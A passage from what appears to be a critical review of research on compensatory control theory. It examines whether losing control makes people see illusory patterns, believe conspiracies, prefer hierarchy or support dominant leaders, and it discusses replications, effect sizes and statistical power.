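Whitson and Galinsky conceded that their samples were small, but argued that a small study needs a large effect to reach significance and that their results were all in the same direction. But large effects are not reassuring when samples are this small. The eight *p*-values in the table are also suspiciously similar, all between .02 and .09. An experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect should produce a *p*-value below .01 nearly six times out of ten. Either low power or selective reporting could produce this cluster.

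Their best evidence comes from an extra study of 86 people, reported in a footnote. Participants who had recalled a lack of control were more likely to suspect a conspiracy than those who had recalled having control (*p* = .002). Whether the supposed conspiracy was against the participant or somebody else made no difference, so the participants weren't just worried about being victims themselves.

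### Seeing less accurately or saying "yes" more readily

Suppose a woman looks at 100 grainy pictures that contain a hidden chair and 100 that contain only noise, and says whether each one contains an image. After writing about a time she lacked control, she says "yes" to more of the noise pictures. She may have become readier to say "yes" when unsure, as the theory would suggest. Or she may have become worse at telling chairs from noise, perhaps because she is still brooding over the memory.

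Counting her mistakes on the noise pictures can't separate these explanations. Researchers also need her answers to the pictures with chairs. Let *H* be the share of those pictures to which she says "yes", and *F* the share of noise pictures to which she says "yes". Signal detection theory, the standard method for such tasks, combines them into two measures:

- sensitivity, *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which measures how well she tells chairs from noise
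- the criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is lower when she is readier to say "yes"

Here *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity has nothing to do with the effect size *d*. With invented numbers:

| | "Yes" to chairs | "Yes" to noise | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before losing control | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
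| Afterwards, if she says "yes" more readily | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Afterwards, if she sees less accurately | 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 |

She sees more imaginary chairs whether she has become readier to say "yes" or less accurate, but she finds more of the real chairs in the first case and fewer in the second.

The 2008 data can't show which of these happened. The dot patterns never contained an image. Some grainy pictures did, but participants saw something in about 95 per cent of those, which left hardly any room for improvement. Participants said "yes" to 43 per cent of the noise pictures after random feedback and to 29 per cent without it. If both groups said "yes" to 95 per cent of the real images, both measures fall, *d*′ from about 2.2 to 1.8 and *c* from about −0.5 to −0.7. Whitson and Galinsky saw the problem and recommended that future studies use images that are harder to find.

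A Norwegian study, *Rationality and perception*, found nearly the reverse of what compensatory control predicts. Participants whose sense of control had been threatened did worse than the comparison group on a pattern task, but they were *less* ready to say that a pattern was there. This looks more like distraction or caution than an effort to find order.

### Uncertain emotions and pleasant events

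Losing control is unpleasant and creates uncertainty, and either could make people look for patterns. In 2015 Whitson, Galinsky and Kay ran three experiments that used emotions to vary the two separately. Worry and fear are unpleasant and involve uncertainty about the world. Hope also involves uncertainty but is usually pleasant. Anger and disgust are unpleasant but involve less uncertainty, and happiness and contentment are pleasant and involve certainty.

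Uncertain emotions made people defend their government more in one experiment and believe more in conspiracies and the paranormal in another. Whether the emotion was pleasant had no effect and did not change the effect of uncertainty. In the last experiment, self-affirmation removed the effect of uncertain emotions.

These results fit the claim that feeling bad isn't enough to make people seek structure. They support an effect of uncertainty more than an effect of lost control, because a student hoping for a good exam result may still feel that her own work will decide it.

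*Lacking Control*, a short article from 2011, reported two experiments in which participants who lacked control in bad circumstances were more likely to see illusory patterns, while those who lacked control in good circumstances saw fewer images than people with full control. The theory has trouble explaining the second result, because good luck is no more orderly than bad luck. If the result is right, it would also help explain why pleasant memories had no effect in Hoogeveen and colleagues' replication on belief in God.

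### Seven experiments with no overall effect

The most direct challenge to the 2008 results came ten years later in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder carried out seven experiments, each comparing people after a control threat with other participants. They grouped them by outcome:

- Three experiments measured magical thinking, the belief that thoughts or rituals can influence events to which they have no ordinary connection.
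- One measured conspiracy beliefs.
- One measured paranormal beliefs.
- Two measured agent detection, the tendency to perceive a person or other living thing in an ambiguous scene.

Overall, the threat had no effect on any of these, and Bayesian analyses gave positive evidence that the effect was absent. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022) report that, contrary to the prediction, people whose control was under threat held weaker conspiracy beliefs.

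The result is hard to blame on an unlucky choice of questionnaire, because it covers a range of outcomes. It is also hard to argue that participants found order in something else, because the 2008 claim was specifically about patterns, superstition and conspiracies.

Van Elk and Lodder mainly blame the recall task for their null results. If they are right, this would also undermine the earlier positive results, as with belief in God, since half of the 2008 experiments used recall. The criticism doesn't apply to the random-feedback experiments, but those had 29 and 36 participants, and the one that measured illusory images didn't find a statistically significant effect.

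### Conspiracy beliefs

In *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs*, Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020) pooled 45 effects from 23 published and unpublished studies. The average effect of lacking control on conspiracy beliefs was *d* = −0.05, which was not significant. It made no difference whether the comparison group had affirmed its control or served as a neutral baseline, what type of threat or participant was involved, or whether the study included a manipulation check.

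The predicted effect was more likely to appear in experiments that measured belief in specific conspiracies than in those that measured belief in general claims, such as that powerful groups secretly direct world events. A loss of control might make people suspicious about particular events without changing their view of how the world works.

But researchers have counted very different things as specific conspiracies. One of the 2008 scenarios involved an increase in e-mails followed by a missed promotion. Van Prooijen and Acker (2015), in *The influence of control on belief in conspiracy theories*, reported that affirming people's control reduced conspiracy belief below a neutral baseline. They asked, among other things, whether Amsterdam city councillors had taken money from construction companies over a new metro line. A person could suspect this without believing in anything like a secret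 world government.

Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, avoided this problem in most of their six online experiments by using established scales. In the first experiment, 272 participants recalled a time they had no control, a time they had complete control, or eating dinner the night before. The instructions for recalling no control and complete control came almost word for word from Whitson and Galinsky.

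This time the manipulation did reduce felt control. On a four-point scale of control over their lives, people who had recalled a lack of control averaged 2.64 and people who had recalled dinner averaged 2.96, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Yet the low-control group scored slightly lower on belief in conspiracies, at 3.66 out of 7 against 3.99. This result is more damaging to the theory than the replication on belief in God, because felt control never fell in that study.

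Stojanov and colleagues then changed their method to see whether the predicted effect would appear. Asking participants about control might have restored some of it, so they left out the manipulation check, but they still found no effect. They replaced the general questions with 15 specific conspiracy theories, including one about a New World Order. Average belief was 3.27 on a nine-point scale after the threat to control and 3.31 without it.

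Across the five pooled experiments, the effect was *d* = −0.03, with a plausible range from −0.20 to 0.13. That range allows for a small effect, but not one close in size to those reported in 2008. The Bayesian results imply odds of between 1.5 to one and about 13 to one in favour of no effect.

They also calculated the statistical power of earlier studies, meaning their chance of detecting an effect of the average size in psychology. Two of the studies that had found the predicted effect had 17 and 22 per cent power. One of the studies that found no effect, by Brendan Nyhan and Thomas Zeitzoff with participants from the Middle East and North Africa, had 88 per cent power. Luck and publication bias would produce this pattern.

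### Is a hostile order better than none?

Another objection is theoretical. In most conspiracy theories, powerful people are doing wrong and the institutions everyone relies on are fraudulent. Stojanov and colleagues doubt that believing this could restore anyone's faith in an orderly world. Belief in God, science or a trusted government also offers order, and people rarely lose friends over it.

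Defenders reply that a frightening explanation can still provide order. Someone who blames a plane crash on a secret plot has an enemy to fear, but she no longer has to accept that planes sometimes crash by chance. An enemy has aims, so she can try to predict what he will do next. In 2010 Daniel Sullivan and colleagues argued along these lines that people exaggerate their enemies' power to make up for a lack of control. Stojanov and colleagues accept that the theory allows for a malevolent controller, but they question why anyone would choose one when there are better options.

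Two of their experiments tested whether losing control raises belief in conspiracies that have a controller, as it should if people want somebody to be in charge, even somebody wicked. They compared theories with a controller, such as "governments control the weather", with theories without one, such as a secret alien base in Antarctica. The two kinds were matched for how plausible and how typical people found them. Among 281 participants, the threat to control did not affect belief in either kind. But average belief was close to 2 on a seven-point scale, and a small effect is hard to detect when most people reject the theories outright.

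The other experiment tested whether people turn to conspiracy beliefs as a last resort, when they can't rely on the government. Its 501 participants first read about the US government's response to a hurricane, either the competent response to Irma in 2017 or the bungled one to Katrina in 2005. If conspiracies are a last resort, people who had lost control should have believed in them more after reading about Katrina. But the loss-of-control group believed no more in conspiracies than the neutral group did, whichever hurricane they had read about. The reply that people prefer a hostile order to chance is coherent, but these experiments didn't find the effects it predicts.

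### People who feel little control in general

The results differ when researchers measure people's sense of control instead of trying to change it. In the two experiments where Stojanov and colleagues asked about control, people who felt less of it believed more in conspiracies, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.22. Correlations of this size are modest, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in belief. Earlier studies had found the same link.

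A long-lasting lack of control might strengthen conspiracy beliefs even if ten minutes of writing can't. But conspiracy beliefs could also make people feel less in control. In an experiment by Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas, people exposed to conspiracy theories about vaccines felt more powerless than people who had read material against those theories. Anxiety, stress or a general tendency to paranoia might also produce both the low control and the belief. Real events offer a better test than a questionnaire. *Perceived lack of control and conspiracy theory beliefs*, the 2022 article by the same three researchers, reports two studies of such events, on political strife and a natural disaster. The researchers found limited support for the idea that a lack of control increases conspiracy beliefs.

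Pattern perception may connect these beliefs to one another even if a loss of control doesn't cause them. In *Connecting the dots* (2018), people who saw patterns in random coin tosses or chaotic paintings were more likely to believe in conspiracies and the supernatural. Seeing patterns in structured paintings did not predict these beliefs. *Paranormal believers are more prone to illusory agency detection than skeptics* (2013) used displays of moving dots that sometimes formed a human figure, and believers were worse than sceptics at telling figures from noise. These are differences between people, and they could exist without any loss of control.

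More recently, Mao, Zeng and colleagues ran several studies in China, including one that used the threat of monkeypox. Their paper, *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs*, linked health threats to conspiracy beliefs and found that seeing patterns and detecting hidden agents helped explain the link. An epidemic is frightening, uncertain and hard to control, so we can't tell from this result which of these matters.

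In *Revisiting feeling of threat and agency detection*, Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) ran a virtual reality experiment with a plan they had fixed in advance. Participants who expected any agents they met to be dangerous were no more likely to detect agents that weren't there. This result is consistent with compensatory control theory, which holds that threat alone is not enough to cause such false detections. To test the theory, the experiment would have had to give some participants control over what happened to them and withhold it from others.

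## Preference for hierarchy, and whether structure helps people act

Friesen, Kay and colleagues (2014), in *Seeking structure in social organization*, proposed that people who lose control come to want hierarchy, an arrangement in which some people have more power and status than others. Most of their experiments first appeared in the lead author's doctoral thesis, *Seeking Structure in Social Organization* (Friesen, 2013). The thesis begins with Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement that declared it had no leader and soon developed ranks of its own. People near the bottom of a hierarchy often support it, though their reasons are less obvious than those of people at the top. Friesen's explanation is that everyone knows what to expect when there are ranks.

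The argument combines three claims:

- People see hierarchies as more orderly than groups of equals.
- People prefer hierarchy more strongly after losing control.
- Working in a hierarchy makes people feel more able to reach their goals.

Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them comes from different studies.

### Do hierarchies look more orderly?

Friesen asked 73 Americans how well words and phrases described "hierarchy" and "equality". He defined hierarchy as a group in which some people are above others, and equality as one in which everybody is on the same level. Participants rated hierarchy as more structured, predictable, stable and efficient. They rated equality as fairer and closer to how people ought to organise themselves, but more chaotic.

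This is good evidence about how Americans picture the two arrangements, but it doesn't show that hierarchies are more orderly. The definition of equality also included nothing about rules. Jurors, for example, have equal votes and follow strict procedures, so participants might have rated a jury very differently from a group described only as equal. Friesen accepts that equal groups can be highly structured and that hierarchies can be disorganized.

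### Do people want hierarchy after losing control?

Friesen ran the experiments online with American adults. In the table, a positive *d* means the threatened group saw or wanted more hierarchy than the comparison group. Most of the *d* values are calculated from averages or test statistics he reports.

| Control threat | People | Outcome | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall task | 99 | Hierarchy seen in a short story | 0.38 | .04 |
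| Article on a volatile economy or a random world | 168 | Preference for hierarchy at work | 0.40 | .02 |
| Recall task | 84 | Preference for hierarchy at work | 0.38 | .08 |
| Recall task (positive event) | 85 | Preference for hierarchy at work | 0.42 | .05 |
| Recall task (positive event) | 72 | Preference for hierarchy at work | 0.27 | .26 |
| Recall task (positive event) | 69 | Preference for hierarchy, after reading that it can be disorderly | −0.54 | .02 |
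| Recall task | 69 | Appeal of "hierarchy-enhancing" jobs | 0.59 | .02 |

The short stories described students planning a presentation or couples planning a holiday. Participants rated how much each character contributed, controlled, influenced and dominated, and Friesen measured hierarchy by the spread of these ratings. A participant who rated three students 5, 2 and 1 was counted as seeing a steep hierarchy, and one who rated them all 2 was counted as seeing none. Threatened participants' ratings were more spread out. But someone who has just written about being helpless may still be thinking of a boss or a landlord, and so may notice who gets their way in a story. The ratings also measure whether participants saw a hierarchy, not whether they wanted one.

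The experiment with 168 people measured preference for hierarchy directly. Some participants read that the economy was like a minefield, others read professors' claims that the world is random, and a neutral group read that American farmers were doing fine. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "Every company needs a boss who is in charge of everybody else" on a seven-point scale. Agreement averaged 5.05 after the economy article, 4.84 after the randomness article and 4.66 after the farming article.

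The neutral group, which most of the other experiments lacked, lets Friesen argue that the threat raised the preference for hierarchy. But most of the increase came from the article on the economy. The article on randomness is the better test of the theory, because someone who has just read that companies are in trouble might think, for practical reasons, that a firm needs a boss who can decide quickly. The difference between the random-world group and the neutral group is not significant on the reported figures (*p* is about .18).

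The questionnaire is also an imperfect measure of preference for hierarchy. One of its six statements was that some people in any business will naturally have more power than others, and people can agree with that even if they resent it.

In the experiment with 85 people, Friesen also measured need for structure. Without a threat, people with a high need for structure wanted more hierarchy than people with a low need, at about 5.0 against 4.3. After the threat, people with a low need also rose to about 5.0, while the others did not change. Friesen had predicted this, reasoning that a threat would strengthen the motive in people who normally feel little of it. The difference between the two groups in the threat's effect fell just short of significance (*p* = .07). Noordewier and Rutjens, by contrast, predicted and found that a loss of control would distress people with a high need for structure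 more. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their results don't contradict each other, but they give the theory little support because it can accommodate both.

The experiment on disorderly hierarchies provides the best evidence that people are attracted to hierarchy for its order. About half of its 141 participants read that ranks can hide confusion, with employees competing for power and unsure of their duties. The passage added that such companies can adapt more easily. Among these readers, recalling a lack of control made hierarchy less appealing. A wish for power or status wouldn't obviously produce that reversal. But the passage described conflict as well as disorder, and people who have just recalled lacking control may want to avoid conflict. Among participants who hadn't read the passage, recalling a lack of control didn't significantly increase the appeal of hierarchy,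 so the experiment didn't clearly show the effect that the passage was expected to reverse.

The experiment on jobs tested whether people prefer hierarchy only because they imagine themselves in charge. Recalling a lack of control made hierarchy-enhancing jobs more appealing whether the jobs were high or low in status, which counts against that explanation. But a "hierarchy-enhancing" job here means one that maintains differences between groups in society. A human resources officer who promotes merit policies has such a job, while one who promotes employment equity does not. Both may have the same manager and rules, so a wish for an orderly workplace can't easily explain why people who recalled a lack of control found only the merit job more appealing.

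Friesen pooled the tests of preference and got an average *d* of 0.41. If that is the true effect, his smaller experiments had only about a 40 to 50 per cent chance of detecting it, so the two tests that missed significance are not strong evidence against it. He deserves credit for reporting them. But the results depended somewhat on which participants he excluded, mostly for careless answers. When he put them back, he could say only that the important *p*-values in two of the experiments stayed below .20.

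A larger problem is that none of these experiments measured whether the threat lowered perceived control. The closest measure was a question about how volatile the economy was. Most of the experiments relied on the recall task, which lowered felt control in Stojanov and colleagues' first experiment but not in the replication by Hoogeveen and colleagues. The experiment with 84 people was Friesen's own follow-up, which combined the recall task with the questionnaire from the experiment on news articles. This is a conceptual replication, meaning that it tests the same idea by different means, and it is weaker evidence than an exact repetition in an independent laboratory.

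### Why order might be useful

The claim that hierarchy makes people feel more capable rests on a separate study in the 2014 article. Friesen and colleagues concluded from it that a hierarchical workplace promotes self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do what a task requires. *Structure in transition* (Gibbs, Ortosky and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier evidence as showing that people who saw their workplace as more hierarchical and its procedures as fairer felt more capable at work. This links people's opinions of their company to their opinions of themselves. The link may arise because employees who are doing well find the ranks above them clearer and fairer than struggling employees do.

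Order might nevertheless help people act as well as comfort them, because planning is useful only if actions have fairly predictable results.

Suppose an employee is considering an evening course that would cost her $5,000 in fees and lost time, and that a promotion would be worth $20,000 to her. Her company's published rules give the course heavy weight. The company promotes 60 per cent of the people who take it and 10 per cent of those who don't. Taking the course would raise her chance by 50 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000, so she should enrol.

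A rival company has no such rules. It promotes 30 per cent of its staff, and nobody can work out how it chooses them. As far as an employee there can tell, the course would make no difference to her chances, so she would be paying $5,000 for nothing. If 40 per cent of the staff at the company with rules take the course, it also promotes 30 per cent of its people, but its rules give them a reason to make an effort.

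Clear rules don't always help people act. A company that promoted strictly by length of service would be more predictable than either of the others. An employee could plan her mortgage around her next promotion, but she would have no reason to take the course. Similarly, a hierarchy can be orderly, but if people can't move up in it, they have no reason to try.

### Reading about leaves

Kay, Laurin and colleagues (2014), in *A functional basis for structure-seeking*, made the bolder claim that merely being exposed to order makes people more willing to pursue their goals. In one experiment, 67 participants named their most important goal and then read a passage about how trees produce leaves. The passage presented this process to some participants as an example of the orderly patterns in nature and to others as an example of natural randomness. Participants then answered three questions on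 seven-point scales about how much they valued their goal and how willing they were to pursue it.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a registered report, repeated this experiment. The project tried to replicate 28 psychological findings with participants from 36 countries and territories.

| | Kay and colleagues | Klein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67 | 6,506 |
| Willingness after reading about order | 5.26 | 5.48 |
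| Willingness after reading about randomness | 4.72 | 5.51 |
| *d* | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Plausible range for *d* | 0.001 to 0.973 | −0.07 to 0.03 |

The original result barely reached statistical significance, and the replication, with nearly a hundred times as many people, found no effect. The project could detect real effects, since 15 of its 28 replications produced a significant result in the original direction. FORRT's *A functional basis for structure-seeking*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists this replication as the only recorded attempt and classifies it as a failure.

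Laurin, Kay and Landau (2018), in *Structure and Goal Pursuit*, responded with a commentary on individual and cultural differences. Such differences can hide an effect in an average, but the original effect of 0.49 could hold for at most about one person in sixteen here, unless reading about order made other people less willing to pursue their goals. If it held for a tenth of the participants and was absent in everyone else, the average would be about 0.05, which is above the replication's plausible range.

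The null result is less informative about whether order in people's own lives helps them act. Trees growing their leaves in an orderly way doesn't improve a student's chance of passing a nursing exam. If the exam board published a syllabus, though, she would know what to study and might well work harder. The replication provides no evidence against that. The experiment also didn't take control away from anyone first, so it didn't test whether order helps people recover from losing control.

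But no one disputed that a syllabus has practical value, and explaining why takes no special psychological theory. Kay and colleagues' distinctive claim was that order in an unrelated part of the world could motivate people. The replication is strong evidence that a short passage about leaves doesn't have this effect.

### When losing control makes people try harder

Greenaway, Storrs and colleagues (2015), in *Loss of control stimulates approach motivation*, found signs that losing control increases approach motivation, the drive to go after something one wants. One might expect the opposite if seeing the world as orderly motivates people. In their first experiment, 104 female psychology students listened to unpleasant sounds through headphones. Some heard the sounds at random intervals, while others triggered the same number themselves by pressing the space bar.

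Students without control felt more energised, powerful, capable and competitive, averaging 5.17 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 4.52 for the others. They also reported more motivation to achieve their goals (6.81 against 6.32), though this difference fell just short of significance (*p* = .055).

A second experiment, with 110 students, tested whether physical arousal explained the effect. All took placebo tablets before hearing the sounds. Students without control again felt more energised and capable if they expected the tablets to do nothing, but control made no difference among those who expected a faster heartbeat and quicker breathing. Greenaway and colleagues concluded that losing control arouses people and that this arousal motivates them, unless they can attribute it to a pill.

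However, random bursts of noise are startling, and being startled might produce the arousal even without a feeling of lost control. It is also odd that people would feel more "powerful" and "capable", two of the four feelings, after losing control. A pilot study had confirmed that people felt less control over the sounds, but not that they felt less control over their lives. There was also no neutral group, so the difference between groups may have arisen because giving oneself unpleasant noises is dispiriting. Greenaway and colleagues also tried a test of aggression and a perceptual test, but neither gave consistent results.

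Greenaway and colleagues don't expect the extra drive that follows a loss of control to last. In a 1967 experiment, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs shocks they could not escape. Later, when the dogs could have escaped by jumping over a low partition, many no longer tried. Greenaway and colleagues suggest that people who lose control first try harder and give up only if those efforts keep failing, which would make sense for any creature that has to find out whether its actions still work.

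This is compatible with the idea that order helps people act, since a person eager to act could still need to know what would work. It fits less well with the claim that hierarchy makes people feel more capable. Greenaway and colleagues suggest that knowing somebody else is in charge may prevent the burst of motivation. If so, hierarchy might soothe people who have lost control without prompting them to act.

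### Veterans and new jobs

Gibbs and colleagues (2025) studied whether people who saw more structure at work felt more capable and had a stronger sense of belonging. They were especially interested in military veterans, who leave a highly regimented institution for civilian jobs that are often much less structured. Two of their main studies were correlational, and one was an experiment.

In the first correlational study, 149 veterans and 101 civilians recalled their first job after leaving the military or finishing their education, and rated how clear the rules and hierarchy were and how regular their routine was. With age, gender and race taken into account, people who reported one standard deviation more structure scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on self-efficacy and 0.64 higher on belonging. The link with belonging was stronger among veterans.

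These links are large, but they come from memories of the same job, and people who enjoyed a job may remember everything about it as better. The second study reduced this problem by asking 497 veterans about their current employer. The link with belonging fell to 0.37, and the link with self-efficacy fell to 0.08 (*p* = .07). The study measured self-efficacy with a single question, which is crude and might explain part of the drop. But it also measured belonging with a single question, and that link weakened much less. The weak link with self-efficacy matters because that outcome bears most directly on whether structure helps people act.

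Neither study shows whether structure makes people feel capable or feeling capable makes people see more structure. Someone who understands her job well will probably find its rules clearer than a colleague who is struggling. Gibbs and colleagues designed their experiment to address this. They asked 200 veterans and 200 civilians to imagine starting a job and reading a welcome email from their manager. In one version, the manager listed the new employee's duties, such as answering a client's questions. In the other, the manager said they were unsure what the job would involve and had no specific expectations.

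People who read the list of duties expected to be more capable (5.48 out of 7 against 4.91) and to feel they belonged more (4.90 against 4.35). Both differences are a little under half a standard deviation. Gibbs and colleagues assigned the emails at random, so the wording caused the difference in expectations.

They don't show that structure in general did so. The list of duties told participants what the job was, and most people feel better prepared for a job when they know what it is. The vague email may also have made the manager look incompetent. At one point, Gibbs and colleagues describe the emails as creating high and low self-efficacy, which is the outcome the emails were meant to affect. The experiment also measured only how well people expected to cope, because nobody did any work.

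Gibbs and colleagues had expected the list of duties to help veterans more than civilians, because veterans were used to order from the military. If anything, it helped civilians more. The list clearly raised civilians' expectations of coping, but the rise among veterans was smaller and not significant (*p* = .16). The veterans had been out of the military for almost 13 years on average, and they were more confident than the civilians whichever email they read. People who already expect to cope may benefit less from a manager's list.

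## Uncertainty and the wish for a strong leader

People who want clear ranks may also care who is at the top. Psychologists distinguish two ways that leaders rise. Dominant leaders give orders, intimidate rivals and punish people who cross them, like a foreman whose crew obeys him because he can fire them. Prestige leaders attract followers who admire their skill and want to learn from them, like a surgeon whose colleagues bring her their hardest cases.

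According to *Rebels with a cause?*, people tend to dislike dominant individuals and are usually reluctant to make them leaders. In *When the appeal of a dominant leader trumps a prestige leader*, Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017) argued that economic uncertainty changes this because it makes people feel less in control of their lives, and they compensate by backing someone who seems decisive enough to take control for them. On this account, supporting a dominant leader compensates for lost control in the same way as believing in a controlling God or trusting a government.

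### Poor neighbourhoods and rising unemployment

The table shows their three studies. The coefficient *b* is the change in the outcome when the measure of economic uncertainty rises by one unit (for votes, the change in the logarithm of the odds). The units differ, so the coefficients can't be compared across rows.

| People | Economic uncertainty | Leader preference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 Americans | Poverty, unemployment and empty housing in their zip code | Trump, Clinton or neither, October 2016 | Trump over Clinton: *b* = 4.51, *p* = .021 |
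| 1,403 Americans | The same | Traits wanted in a local leader | Dominance: *b* = 1.02, *p* = .035; prestige: *b* = −0.87, *p* = .016 |
| 138,323 people in 69 countries | Yearly change in national unemployment | Approval of a leader who can ignore parliament and elections | *b* = 0.01, *p* < .001 |

The voting study treats Donald Trump as the dominant candidate and Hillary Clinton as the prestige candidate. In a pretest, people had rated Trump higher than Clinton on dominance (5.51 against 4.71 out of 7) and lower on prestige (3.54 against 4.68). But people in struggling neighbourhoods were also more likely to choose *neither* candidate rather than Clinton (*b* = 4.27, *p* = .008), by almost as much as they were to choose Trump over her. Hardship seems to have been linked more to rejecting Clinton than to liking Trump. Her party held the presidency, so voters who blamed the government for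 their town's decline had a reason to reject her whatever her opponent was like.

Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi (2021), in *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?*, reanalysed the same data. Adding economic uncertainty raised the share of variation in votes explained by the model only from 22.2 to 22.7 per cent, while political ideology mattered far more. The more liberal people were, the more dominant they found Trump (*r* = .57) and the less dominant they found Clinton (*r* = −.45). Many of Trump's voters may have thought they were choosing the leader they admired, so a vote for him is a poor measure of a preference for dominant leaders. The data also didn't include voters' education or race, both of which seem to have affected the election.

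The study of local leaders avoids this problem because participants said directly which traits they wanted, such as getting one's own way regardless of others. It is the best of the three on this point, but the effect looks small. The size of the coefficients suggests that the index is an average of three rates written as proportions. If so, people in a neighbourhood where all three rates were ten percentage points higher would rate dominance about a tenth of a point higher on a seven-point scale.

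The study of 69 countries has a very large sample, but everyone surveyed in the same country in the same year gets the same unemployment figure, so there are at most a few hundred separate figures. Kakkar and Sivanathan grouped people by country, which only partly accounts for this. The survey also questioned different people each time, so it can't show that anyone who lost a job went on to want a different kind of leader.

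### How much runs through felt control?

Only the 69-country study tested whether felt control links unemployment to the wish for a dominant leader. It used data from the World Values Survey, in which people rate how much control they have over their lives on a ten-point scale. The test estimates how much felt control falls as unemployment rises, and how much the wish for a dominant leader rises as felt control falls. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of unemployment's effect that occurs through felt control.

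The indirect effect through felt control was 0.0002 points on a four-point scale, roughly 2 per cent of the total effect of unemployment, which was about 0.01 points. With 138,323 people, even an effect this small can be highly statistically significant.

Safra, Baumard and Chevallier (2018), in *No strong evidence that authoritarian attitudes are driven by a lack of control*, argued that distrust was a more likely explanation for the link than lack of control. Kakkar and Sivanathan, in *Reply to Safra et al.*, objected that this explanation had no theory behind it and that the measure of distrust was crude, since about 74 per cent of people reported distrust. After accounting for distrust, they still found an indirect effect through felt control, though its size was now 0.0001.

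Figures in their reply give another measure of the link's size. For each point less control people felt, their approval of a dominant leader was between 0.0015 and 0.006 points higher on a four-point scale. Someone who feels no control would therefore approve of such a leader by at most about 0.05 points more than someone who feels complete control. The link probably exists, but it is too weak to explain why voters turn to strongmen.

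Distrust may matter because someone who expects her neighbours to cheat whenever they can get away with it has reason to want a leader who punishes cheats. Chen and colleagues (2021) discuss research in which dominant leaders sometimes benefited their groups when they had the power to punish.

Jiménez and colleagues studied felt control again in 52,325 people from 54 countries, using people's own hardships, such as going without food or medicine, instead of national unemployment. Several hardships predicted approval of a leader who ignores parliament. Felt control had no reliable effect once the model included the hardships.

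Kakkar and Sivanathan also ran a supplementary experiment in which they manipulated people's sense of control, and they reported support for the same mechanism. In principle this is their best evidence of cause, but others need to repeat it. When Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and colleagues tried to replicate claims from 164 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, they succeeded for about half of the papers. The reanalyses by Jiménez and Safra and their colleagues can't replace a repeat of the experiment, because they test what the existing survey data show, not whether new participants would react in the same way.

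### What a question about parliament measures

The World Values Survey asks people what they think of "having a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Kakkar and Sivanathan count approval as a preference for a dominant leader and call the question a conservative test because it describes someone willing to disregard the constitution.

Suppose a woman lives in a country where parliament has failed to pass a budget for two years and the police have just arrested six of its members for taking bribes. She loses her job, then tells a survey that a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections would be "fairly good". She may be expressing frustration with parliament rather than a wish for order. Her brother, who likes everything in its place, might answer "very bad", because fixed election dates and set procedures for passing laws keep politics orderly, and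 a leader who ignored them would be unpredictable.

Rising unemployment would make people more discontented with their government, so it could raise approval of a strong leader without changing how much order anyone wants. The survey also asks about another alternative to politicians, "having experts, not government, make decisions", which helps test this explanation. Jiménez and colleagues used this question to measure preference for prestige leaders, and found that the hardships that predicted approval of a strong leader also predicted approval of rule by experts. That would fit discontent with government, or a wish for leadership of any kind, better than a specific preference for dominant leaders.

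However, in the full models, the coefficients for all five economic hardships and all three worries about war and terrorism are identical to two decimal places for the question about a dictator and the question about a panel of experts. Eight matches would be a remarkable coincidence, and an error in the analysis or the reporting could easily produce them. Until somebody reruns the models, the finding about experts deserves little weight.

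### Doubts about oneself

Uncertainty might also draw people to forceful leaders without any loss of control. *From Uncertainty to Extremism* (Hogg, 2014) summarises Hogg's uncertainty-identity theory, in which people who doubt who they are can reduce that doubt by identifying with a group, particularly a distinctive one that tells its members what to believe and how to behave. Groups with strong, directive leaders are often good at reducing such doubt.

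After a company merges with a rival, an employee may have the same pay and duties but no longer know what sort of company she works for or whether she belongs there. A boss who sets firm rules may appeal to her because he makes clear what "we" do here.

Rast, Hogg and Giessner (2013), in *Self-uncertainty and support for autocratic leadership*, surveyed 215 employees about how uncertain they were about themselves, how autocratic their organisation's leader was, and how much they supported that leader. Employees who were less uncertain about themselves gave more support to non-autocratic leaders, while those who were more uncertain gave more support to autocratic ones.

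The link they found was how typical of the group the leader seemed, rather than control, as uncertainty-identity theory predicts. But a survey taken at one time can't show what causes what. An employee who likes her boss for other reasons may come to see him as typical of the company, and working under an autocrat may itself make people doubt themselves.

Later work makes the role of typicality less clear. Kincaid (2022) writes that uncertainty can increase support for autocratic leaders and for leaders who are not typical of their group. Ouyang, Kincaid and colleagues described the research on uncertainty and typical leaders as mixed, and examined whether incumbency matters. If uncertainty can make both typical and untypical leaders more attractive, the theory has to predict which will happen.

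Kincaid also suggests that autocratic leaders may stir up uncertainty on purpose, which is another reason to be careful with surveys. A candidate who tells every rally that the country is out of control may persuade his supporters, who will then report less control *because* they support him.

### Inequality and an imaginary country

In *Our Country Needs a Strong Leader Right Now*, Sprong, Jetten and colleagues (2019) proposed that economic inequality makes people feel that society is breaking down, a perception sociologists call anomie, and that people then want a strong leader to put things right.

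The first survey covered 6,112 students in 28 countries. Students in more unequal countries wanted a strong leader more, as did students who *thought* their country was more unequal. Anomie helped explain the link with perceived inequality but not the link with actual inequality. The questions were general, such as whether the country needs strong leadership to overcome its difficulties, and someone who admired a wise and patient prime minister could say yes. A survey of 515 Australians therefore added questions about a leader willing to break rules and challenge democratic values. Perceived inequality still predicted support for such a leader, and anomie again helped explain the link.

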